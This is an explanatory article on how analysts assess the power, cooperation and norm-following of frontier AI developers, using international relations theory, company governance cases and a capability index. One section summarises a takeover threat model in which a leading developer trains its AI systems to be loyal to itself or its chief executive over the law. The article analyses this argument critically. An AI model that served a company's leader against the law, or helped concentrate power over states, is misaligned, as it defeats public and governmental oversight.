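# How analysts assess the power and cooperation of frontier AI developers

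## Frontier developers and the three questions asked about them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable available at the time. Few companies have the enormous computing capacity this requires, and most of those are in the United States and China. Analysts ask three questions about these companies that they have long asked about states and large banks: how much power each one has, whether it works with others to limit shared dangers, and whether it behaves as an actor in its position should. To answer these questions, analysts borrow frameworks, which are sets of concepts and assumptions about which facts matter and how to interpret them. Two analysts with different frameworks can reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct.

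California has written a more precise definition into law. The state's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This definition would exclude a company that reached the frontier with less computing, and include one that used more than 10^26 operations on a mediocre model. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, since it told a state department to review the definitions every year. The relative definition is more useful for judging power and conduct, because these companies are set apart by their lead over everyone else.

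The main developers in the United States at the end of 2026 are:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a private company under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. After a restructuring in October 2025 the Foundation held 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, as The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reported.
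- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, a listed company in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes.
- Meta is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.

In China:

- Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models, trades in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of senior managers nominates most of its directors.
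- DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, controls it.
- Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, is private, with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.
- Xiaomi, better known for phones, trades in Hong Kong, and its founder Lei Jun holds a majority of the votes.

Europe's one usual candidate is Mistral AI of Paris, a private company whose largest shareholder since 2025 has been the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Whether Mistral is close enough to the frontier to count is debatable. *The AI Balance of Power*, by the political scientist Adam Segal, reports that the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three, which gives a rough idea of the gap.

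Owning shares in a developer does not determine who controls it. The OpenAI Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it is a minority stake, and the Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint the directors. Control of Anthropic is divided. The founders can carry any ordinary shareholder vote, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). One can read such arrangements as protecting a public mission or as protecting the insiders who run the company, and the documents alone are consistent with both readings.

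### Companies that choose with others in mind

A company is a strategic actor when it bases its choices on what it expects rivals and governments to do. A bakery acts strategically if it keeps its prices low because it expects the shop across the street to undercut it, but not if it simply sets them by the cost of flour. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so many of their decisions are strategic. A two-month delay for safety testing does a developer little harm if rivals delay too, but may do it great harm if they use the time to win over customers.

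The stock listings of 2026 illustrate this. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not go public that year, because concerns about safety and alignment made it the wrong time (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Anthropic listed two months later. The Korea Times pointed out that the first company to list had an advantage, because investors who come to fear that they hold too much AI stock may decline to buy the next company's shares. How much OpenAI stood to lose by waiting therefore depended on what Anthropic did. Altman's motive is unclear from these events, since either a sincere worry about safety or a calculation about the market could have led to the same announcement.

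Government policy also affects developers' decisions. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. A developer deciding how much to spend preparing for New York's law had to guess whether the law would survive. Segal argues that governments, in turn, cannot do without the companies as partners, because knowledge about the newest models sits mainly inside them. He argues that this knowledge also makes the companies geopolitical actors in their own right. He compares the $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

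### Power, cooperation and norms

Power comes in three forms. Resource power is what an actor owns or controls, such as computing capacity, revenue, models, staff and users. Relational power is the ability to get a particular actor to do something it otherwise would not, a definition that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl in the 1950s. Structural power is the ability to shape the conditions, dependencies and rules under which others choose. A company can have much of one form and little of another. For example, the owner of the world's largest data centre may be unable to influence any regulator.

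Cooperation means that each party changes its conduct and gives something up so that all of them are better off. This definition excludes much of what press releases call cooperation, such as merely signing a joint statement or taking a step the company would have taken anyway. The term does not imply approval, since members of a price cartel also cooperate with one another, at their customers' expense.

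A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave. Every frontier developer uses specialised chips, but this is not a norm, because nobody thinks worse of a company that finds a way to do without them. Following a norm also differs from compliance, which means doing what one has promised or is required to do. A company may comply with a rule only because it fears a fine, or keep to a policy of its own that no one else shares.

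People often conflate the three questions, typically by calling a company "responsible" as if that answered all of them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why this is a mistake. In late 2025 and early 2026, they disagreed over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, even while, according to Segal, Claude was supporting American operations in Iran.

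A single grade for the episode would omit most of the findings on power, cooperation and norms. The evidence on power is mixed. The military's continued use of the model suggests that it was hard to replace, which is a resource. But Anthropic could not get the Pentagon to accept its terms, and the Pentagon could punish it for insisting on them, so Anthropic had little relational power over the Pentagon. The episode establishes very little about cooperation. Anthropic held to a limit to its own disadvantage, which meets half of the definition, but the other half depends on whether rival developers held to the same limit. Whether Anthropic complied with norms depends on which norm is meant. People who think developers ought to keep their systems out of autonomous weapons will say that it kept a norm despite the harm to itself, while those who think a military supplier ought to leave lawful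 uses to an elected government will say that it broke one.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise does not depend on what rivals do, so keeping it would be restraint, and would become cooperation only if other developers slowed down too. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told The Korea Times that the real test of such commitments comes when the public benefit gets costly.

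### Three explanations from international relations

International relations, the branch of political science that studies dealings between states, has the most developed vocabulary for these questions. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field's theories into three broad explanations of why rules and organisations take the form they do. These correspond to realism, liberalism and constructivism, but the article treats them as sources of narrower hypotheses, and an analyst may use more than one.

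The first explanation stresses power. States worry about how much they gain relative to others, which makes deep cooperation hard, and powerful states design rules that favour the outcomes they already wanted. An analyst who holds this view expects AI rules to reflect the rivalry between the United States and China, and the European Union's use of its large market to set standards for everyone else.

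A second family of theories starts from shared interests and the institutions that serve them. Actors who would all gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one because they lack information about each other, cannot commit to keeping their promises, or find bargaining too expensive. Institutions reduce these problems, and their design should fit the particular problem, including the number of parties and how uncertain the future is.

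Explanations based on ideas hold that actors' views of proper conduct can change. Campaigners promote a new norm, organisations teach it to newcomers, and behaviour eventually changes as a result. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of civil society groups that pressed for fundamental rights in the European Union's AI policy.

The three questions can lead to different explanations of the same fact. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Such a framework is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. An analyst who focuses on power would say that the leading companies wrote the rules before governments could, and wrote them to suit themselves. One who focuses on interests would say that each company gains if customers and regulators trust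 the industry, and that published policies let rivals see what the others intend. One who focuses on ideas would say that serious developers are now expected to publish such a document. The count of twelve fits all three explanations, so on its own it doesn't favor any of them. Distinguishing between them would take further evidence, such as whether companies keep a burdensome safeguard when outsiders can't check. SB 53 now also requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, so a document that appeared in 2026 may show only that a company was complying with the law.

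Tallberg and colleagues mostly explain arrangements made by states. They treat companies as bodies that have preferences about regulation and the money and expertise to promote them, and they cite researchers who accuse firms of "ethics washing", or embracing non-binding guidelines while avoiding binding rules. Scholars have only begun to examine whether a theory built for states can apply to companies at all. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Ingvild Bode found that they had concentrated on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, and that closer study of the relevant actors was still an emerging theme.

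### Frameworks from other fields

Political economy studies how markets and political authority shape each other. It is especially useful here for tracing who depends on whom, which a list of Anthropic's assets would mostly leave out. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold a $26 billion private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, The Tech Portal reported. These companies design or make chips, rent out computing capacity or, in Alphabet's case, build a rival model. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

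Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Analysts use it to work out what each side would do in response to every possible move by the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, while in an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so. A race to release a model can look like either game from outside, but the remedies for the two are quite different.

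Organisation studies looks inside the company, where founders, directors, safety staff and sales teams want different things, and a written policy may have only a loose connection to daily work. Finally, public scorecards rate developers on a fixed set of indicators. They are less a theory than a measuring tool, though the choice of indicators involves assumptions about what counts as good conduct.

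| Framework | Its question | Evidence it looks for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (international relations) | Who can impose an outcome, and who gains relative to whom? | Capabilities, rivalry, state backing, rules that suit the strong | Restraint that brings no advantage; disputes inside a company |
| Interests and institutions (international relations) | What shared gain is available, and what stands in its way? | Common risks, monitoring, means of making promises binding | Unequal bargaining; changes in what actors want |
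| Ideas (international relations) | What do actors think is proper, and where did the idea come from? | Justifications, criticism of violators, spread of a practice | Self-interest behind principled language |
| Political economy | Who depends on whom for capital, chips and customers? | Contracts, ownership, suppliers, lobbying | Conviction; the effect of particular leaders |
| Game theory | What is each side's best move, given the others' moves? | Payoffs, beliefs about rivals, timing, ability to observe | Where the payoffs come from; players with divided minds |
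| Organisation studies | Who inside the company decides, and does policy reach practice? | Board powers, incentives, departures, internal procedures | Pressure from rivals and states |
| Public scorecards | How does each company compare on the same indicators? | Published policies, test results, survey answers | Undisclosed conduct; power; reasons for a score |

### Commitments and laws, 2023 to 2028

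Most risk management by frontier developers is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but several American states have begun to require parts of it.

- July 2023: Seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing before release.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies from several regions sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks.
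- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) records.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act. An amendment follows on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.
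- 6 July 2026: Illinois becomes the first state to mandate independent safety audits when its governor signs SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028.

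## Can a theory made for states be applied to a company?

Scholars built the theories of international relations to explain states, and their conclusions depend on assumptions about what a state is. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard statement of modern realism, assumed that states have no government above them and want at least to survive. He inferred that each state looks after its own security, and that states tend to join forces against any state that grows too strong. An analyst who predicts, by the same reasoning, that the smaller developers will join forces against OpenAI can rely on Waltz only if his assumptions are also true of companies.

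An analyst can check this before borrowing a theory:

1. List what the theory assumes about its actors.
2. Note which conclusions depend on each assumption.
3. Compare each assumption with a particular company at a particular date.
4. Drop any conclusion whose assumption fails, unless there is separate evidence for it.

Such a test is needed even though Waltz took much of his reasoning from economics and compared states to firms in a market, because he also pointed out that governments surround markets with laws, while nothing comparable surrounds states. A more serious objection comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. This is reasonable when there is a long record to test predictions against, as there is for states, where historians can supply centuries of wars and alleged balances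 of power. But frontier developers have existed for little more than a decade, so for now analysts can do little beyond checking the assumptions.

| Assumption about states | What theorists infer from it |
|---|---|
| No authority stands above the actor | Promises are hard to enforce, so each actor relies on itself |
| Survival is the first aim | The actor gives up other aims when its existence is in danger |
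| It has a monopoly of legitimate force at home | Rivals fear attack, and watch who gains relative to whom |
| It has a territory and a population | It can tax and conscript, and its size is a guide to its power |
| It decides as one | Its conduct reveals a consistent set of aims |
| It cannot leave by sale, merger or bankruptcy | Rivals will meet again, so reputation and retaliation matter |

### Checking a developer against the list

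The assumption that no authority stands above the actor is false for companies within their own country. OpenAI could complete its restructuring in 2025 only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes how a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers in June 2026. That month the heads of several developers also sat with G7 leaders at their summit in France. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would follow American law, according to InternetUA's *Новий світовий порядок* (2026).

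The inference that promises are hard to enforce does not hold between two American developers. They could sign a contract to delay a release, and either could sue if the other broke it. Competition law might forbid the contract, a difficulty that states do not have. The inference holds much better between an American developer and a Chinese one, because no regulator has power over both.

Survival is a more plausible first aim, since a developer that runs out of money cannot pursue any other. But directors may lawfully close or sell a company, and shareholders often gain when they do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Few national constitutions contain a similar commitment. OpenAI might not keep the promise, but an analyst can't rule out a step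 merely because it would endanger the company, or assume that a damaging step must have a hidden benefit.

Developers have no soldiers or police. The closest they come to coercion is withdrawing a service, and Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing capacity or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Realists argue that states worry about relative gains because a neighbour that grows faster may one day attack. A rival laboratory that pulls ahead may take a developer's customers and staff, but it can't attack. An analyst who claims that developers must care about relative position above all else therefore needs another reason, such as evidence that the first company to reach a certain capability will take the whole market.

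A company's users are not a population in the sense that a theory of states requires, even though ChatGPT has more users than most countries have people. Users pay no taxes to OpenAI and can leave in a minute, and the company's data centres stand on land that some state governs. Comparing the sizes of companies and countries can also mislead. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) places Nvidia's market value just below Germany's gross domestic product and just above Japan's. Market value is what investors think a company is worth, including all its expected future profits, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in one year, so the comparison doesn't mean that Nvidia can spend as much as Japan or command as many people. Companies do have customers who depend on them, however. A hospital that has built its software around one model cannot switch quickly, which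 gives the developer some of the hold that a state has over its residents.

The analogy between states and companies fails most clearly in the last row of the table. DeepMind was an independent British laboratory until Google bought it in 2014. Tugendhat and Ahlberg, in *The Two Empires of AI*, observe that its staff are still in London but now work under American corporate governance, and would come under American export controls in a crisis. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another developer, without buying the company. Bankruptcy may be less likely for the largest developers. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, expects that if OpenAI's business failed, someone would rescue it or merge it with a stronger company, because too much money depends on it.

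Theories of cooperation between states often assume that the same players will meet repeatedly, so a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. A developer whose owners expect to sell it in two years has less reason to fear that punishment, and the buyer may not feel bound by the seller's promises. If Jagannathan is right about a rescue, managers who expect one also have less reason to avoid large risks.

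### The technopolar argument and its critics

The best-known case for treating technology companies like states is "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. The title plays on "unipolar" and "bipolar", terms for a world with one or two dominant states. The article's central recommendation, as reported in Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021), was to start thinking of the biggest technology companies as "similar to states".

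Bremmer's main evidence is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used, all without any government telling them to. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer argues that such companies hold a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they created it and write its rules. He adds that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, first discovered Russian hackers inside US government agencies. Newman gives a recent parallel from AI, Anthropic's report that it disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships.

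By 2025 Bremmer had changed the argument considerably. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he still cited a case of a company acting alone, in which Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships and the Pentagon could not change his mind. But he now also held that AI and other frontier technologies could not grow without state support. He wrote that technology leaders in America were trying to capture the government instead of escaping it, and that companies in China served the Communist Party. If he is right, analysts may need to study companies in both countries together with their home states, and a theory that sets the two against each other will miss much of what happens.

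Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, replied to the first article within weeks. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces passages in which he points out that people turn to governments in emergencies, and that companies owe their legal privileges, including limited liability, to governments. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales. Walt also doubted that control of digital space mattered as much as Bremmer thought. Clifford's *TiB 195* quotes him as writing that "Physical space is essential; digital space is optional". This seems less convincing for governments and hospitals that now run on cloud computing, but the cloud itself needs land and electricity.

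In *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner uses events from 2022 to argue against Bremmer. China's government had made clear that it would rather see TikTok shut down than let an American company buy it. Washington had restricted chip exports although this hurt Apple and Intel, and Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and then had to accept European rules for running it. Drezner thinks that people underestimate how much capital depends on the state. Frontier developers depend on it for data centre permits and power lines as well as access to chips. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices in international negotiations on AI, even when companies take part. However, his evidence comes from forums that states set up, where they would be expected to make those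 choices.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Drezner accepts that big technology companies have some independent effect on world politics, and Bremmer accepts that corporations are creations of the state and that governments can restrain them. The remaining dispute is whether governments will do so. *How technology is reshaping the world order* (2026) attributes governments' hesitation to their reliance on the companies for economic growth and national security. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth instead sees governments already moving to contain the power that companies gain from controlling digital infrastructure.

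The most informative cases are those in which a company and a government wanted different things and the government pushed hard. Musk's social network X refused an order from Brazil's Supreme Court to block certain accounts, but gave in after the court blocked X in the country. Musk got his way over Crimea, but in Bremmer's account the Pentagon tried to persuade him rather than ordering him. The events of January 2021 are even less informative, because no government tried to stop the companies. Such restraint could mean that the state was weak or that it didn't mind.

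*The Technopolar World* (Aiken, Allen and colleagues, 2025), written by eight students at Columbia University, tries to make the question more precise by distinguishing three roles a company can play. A company is an object when states fight over it, as they did over TikTok, and an arena when others use its services for their own political ends, as protesters used Facebook in the Arab Spring. It is an actor only when it makes its own choices and intends a geopolitical result. This definition is useful because it keeps analysts from assuming that an important company must be an actor. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is vital to several governments but is mostly an object.

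Aiken and colleagues also score nine companies for their potential to act, on a scale from 1 to 8. SpaceX, X and Facebook get 5, while TSMC and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE get 2. A company gains points for factors such as advanced technology and light regulation. Private ownership adds two points, while a stock market listing adds one. A company loses points for government contracts and for making products that matter to national security.

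The totals deserve little weight, and Aiken and colleagues themselves call the quantification flawed. Every company scores zero on one of the seven indicators, a history of legal disputes abroad, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. They don't score OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the index implies that Anthropic lost a point by listing on the Nasdaq, and that a developer becomes less of an actor as its government comes to need it more. Segal takes almost the opposite view, treating the state's need for frontier laboratories as a source of their power. Both effects may be real, because a military customer gives a developer influence but also supervises it. Aiken and colleagues expect supervision to outweigh influence in the long run, and conclude that a technopolar world is unlikely.

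### The East India Company as a test case

Some companies, which historians call company-states, had far more of a state's powers than any AI developer has. The largest was the English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia. It took control of Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757 and won the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, and it made war and signed treaties on its own account. It passes the tests of force, territory and population that OpenAI fails.

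The East India Company failed the test of having no authority above it. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772, and Parliament lent it money and in return began to supervise its government of India. Parliament tightened this supervision in 1784, ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. The Crown took over its territories in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, and the company ceased to exist in 1874. Aiken and colleagues conclude that it was sovereign only as far as the Crown allowed.

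Bremmer argues that the East India Company precedent understates what technology companies can do, because the company worked in physical space and through governments, whereas technology companies work in a space they made themselves. But the East India Company was formidable because of its physical control, which technology companies lack. The history supports the critics on the final outcome, since the Crown replaced the company as ruler. The timing is less reassuring, because Crown rule began a century after the Battle of Plassey, and much of the damage to Bengal came early in that period.

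Whether the East India Company resembled a state also depended on the place. In London it was a corporation that needed Parliament to renew its charter, but in Bengal it was the government, and the local ruler could do little about it. A frontier developer might likewise be subordinate to the US government and still be able to dictate terms to a small country that depends on its models.

A company that governs territory can still be taken over or sell its land, as other company-states did. The Dutch East India Company fell deep into debt, and the Dutch state took it over in the 1790s. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its enormous lands in North America to Canada in 1870 for £300,000 and continued as a retailer.

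### Cotra's argument that a company could overpower nations

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues that a leading AI developer could come to hold a different kind of power from that of past and present companies. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, so their products are currently fairly interchangeable. But if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously, a lead of the same length could mean a huge difference in capability.

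Suppose that capability, however measured, doubles every *T* months. A developer that is *L* months ahead then has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the capability of its rival. A three-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.2 if the doubling time is twelve months, and 8 if it is one month. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the conclusion depends much more on the speed of progress than on today's ranking.

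Cotra describes two ways in which such a lead could become power over a state. The police and the military might come to rely on the leading company's systems, because nothing else could protect them from attacks by equally advanced AI. If the company had trained these systems to be loyal to itself or its chief executive, the government would in effect be working through someone else's agents. Or the company might sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Her argument needs several premises:

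- Automated research produces a rapid feedback loop, usually called an intelligence explosion.
- One company is some months ahead when this begins, and its rivals can't close the gap by copying or stealing its work.
- Neither governments nor other developers have an adequate defence against its systems.
- The systems obey the company or its leader instead of the law, or the company keeps them for itself.
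- The government does not step in first.

Cotra doesn't defend the last premise, and a reader called Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The route through weapons also seems to need more than research, because someone has to build the weapons on land where the state can send inspectors or cut the electricity. Cotra calls this route plausible, which is weaker than the "good chance" she gives to one company pulling far ahead. The route through dependence is harder to dismiss, because the government would buy the systems willingly and might not notice who they were loyal to.

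If the premises held, the company would have force and no effective authority above it, and theories made for states would fit it much better than they do today. Analysts therefore need to repeat the assumption test as the technology changes. Cotra wants to prevent this outcome by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law, and by having a third party check both. She is wary of simply keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves each less time for safety.

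### Three models of a decision

Cotra treats the company as a single mind with a single purpose, except where she worries about a chief executive who secretly trains a model to obey him. Most theories of international politics make the same simplification about states. The political scientist Graham Allison questioned it in a 1969 article and in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways.

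His rational actor model treats a government as one person who has goals and picks the best way to achieve them. An analyst using it asks what the Soviet Union hoped to gain by placing missiles in Cuba. The second model treats a government as a collection of organisations that follow their routines. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites as they did at home, which made them easy for American spy planes to recognise. No planner who wanted secrecy would have chosen that layout. The third model treats a decision as the result of bargaining between people with different jobs and interests. On this account, the American blockade came out of arguments among President Kennedy's advisers, several of whom had wanted an air strike.

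OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is a good case for comparing the models. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Greg Brockman, the chairman, lost his seat and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

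By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, who stayed on, and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

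The rational actor model has to explain why one actor dismissed its chief executive and took him back five days later. It can if the actor is the nonprofit board and its goal is the nonprofit's mission. The directors thought they could not oversee a man they did not trust, then changed course when they learned that nearly all the staff might leave if he was removed. Many commentators at the time said the board's goal was to stop a dangerous rush to build powerful AI. But according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, there had been a breakdown in trust, and the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached this conclusion.

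Even if the model has the board's goal right, it doesn't explain why the board seemed unprepared for Microsoft and the staff to react, which a board that reasoned carefully would have expected. Allison's organisational model helps explain this. Directors of a nonprofit see mainly what managers choose to send them, and Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Three directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The board had a procedure for the dismissal but apparently none for reassuring investors and employees afterwards. Meanwhile, ChatGPT kept running because the people who ran it kept doing their jobs.

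The bargaining model explains the most about the outcome. Altman had the loyalty of the staff, and Microsoft could offer them computing capacity and money. Employees also had a financial reason to support Altman, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without him. The directors had little leverage beyond their legal right to decide. The settlement was nobody's first choice. Altman got his job back, but he had to accept an investigation and did not regain his board seat until the following March.

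The company's survival was also negotiable. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with its mission. According to press reports, the directors also approached Anthropic about a merger. A theory that assumes a company puts its own survival first would have ruled out both.

The bargaining model needs inside information, which usually comes from people with reasons to slant their accounts. Once the result is known, an analyst can also nearly always find a bargain that fits it. The rational actor model takes less work and is often good enough for routine matters such as pricing, but it is a poor guide when a company reverses itself within days or its senior people contradict one another in public.

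### Who appoints the directors

How far a developer acts as a unit depends partly on who can replace its leaders. Meta comes closest to having a single decision-maker, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can remove any director. Explaining Meta's conduct by his aims is therefore less risky than explaining OpenAI's by Altman's was in 2023, when the board dismissed him. *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover* (LaForge, 2025) recommends studying the governance of technology companies the way one studies the political systems of states, and the developers differ enough to make this worthwhile.

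When a laboratory has a parent company, the parent may be the real decision-maker. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the talks ended without one, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. A statement by Google DeepMind about its principles is therefore weak evidence of what Alphabet will do when following them would cost it money. The same caution applies to xAI, which now has to compete for money with SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

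Investors can have influence without any right to appoint directors. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it did more than any director to decide the result. No one would have expected this from the shares and votes set out in the company's documents. Microsoft had this influence because OpenAI's staff had somewhere else to go and Microsoft could supply the computers.

Foundations and trusts raise the reverse problem, because they may have a right they can't use. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, much as the old board could remove Altman. The crisis suggests that such a right gives its holder little power if using it would make the staff leave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has never faced a comparable test in public. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers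 without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing, the trust's independence depends on who holds the votes and how large the supermajority must be.

### Employees as political actors

The letter that brought Altman back suggests that employees may be worth studying in their own right. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that the researchers and engineers who build AI systems are actors in geopolitics. Governments have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, so Reis expects regulation to fall short and looks for a check inside the companies. Skilled AI workers are scarce and can easily change jobs, which gives them bargaining power that most employees lack. They also make design choices that affect what a system can do and for whom.

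Reis's clearest example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The protesters made their own choice and wanted to affect military policy, so they meet the definition of an actor that Aiken and colleagues apply to companies. But the programme continued with other contractors, so the protesters changed Google's conduct more than the Pentagon's.

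Google and Amazon workers also published a letter against a cloud contract with Israel, but the companies kept the contract. Reis acknowledges that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years. The paper argues a position and does not count how often employees' attempts to change company policy have failed, so the success over Maven may be unusual. The OpenAI letter was far more effective than either protest, but its signatories wanted their chief executive back and had shares to sell. It is therefore much stronger evidence that employees have power than that they will use it for political ends.

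Employees' power also depends on how badly companies need them. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft wanted to hire them and nobody could replace them quickly. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Cotra's argument supposes, the threat to resign will lose much of its force when an internal check would matter most.

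## Measuring a developer's resources

Most attempts to measure power start with resources, because analysts can count them. For states, the usual tool is the Composite Index of National Capability, which gives each country one number a year. It comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, an academic data set that covers 1816 to 2022. An analyst can build a similar index for frontier developers, though several parts of it work badly for companies.

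### How the index for states works

The index uses six measures: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. For each one, the analyst divides the country's amount by the world total to get its share. The score *C* is the average of the six shares:

*C* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) / 6

A country with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers has a share of 0.015 on that measure. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the example of a country with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076. Its score is the average of these shares, 0.031, meaning it has about 3 percent of the world's material capabilities.

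The equal weights are a convention. One percent of the world's steel counts as much as one percent of its military spending, which helps explain why the index has put China above the United States for most of this century. The scores are also sensitive to mistakes in the data. Someone once entered the number of Russian soldiers in 2000 as 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, which alone raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

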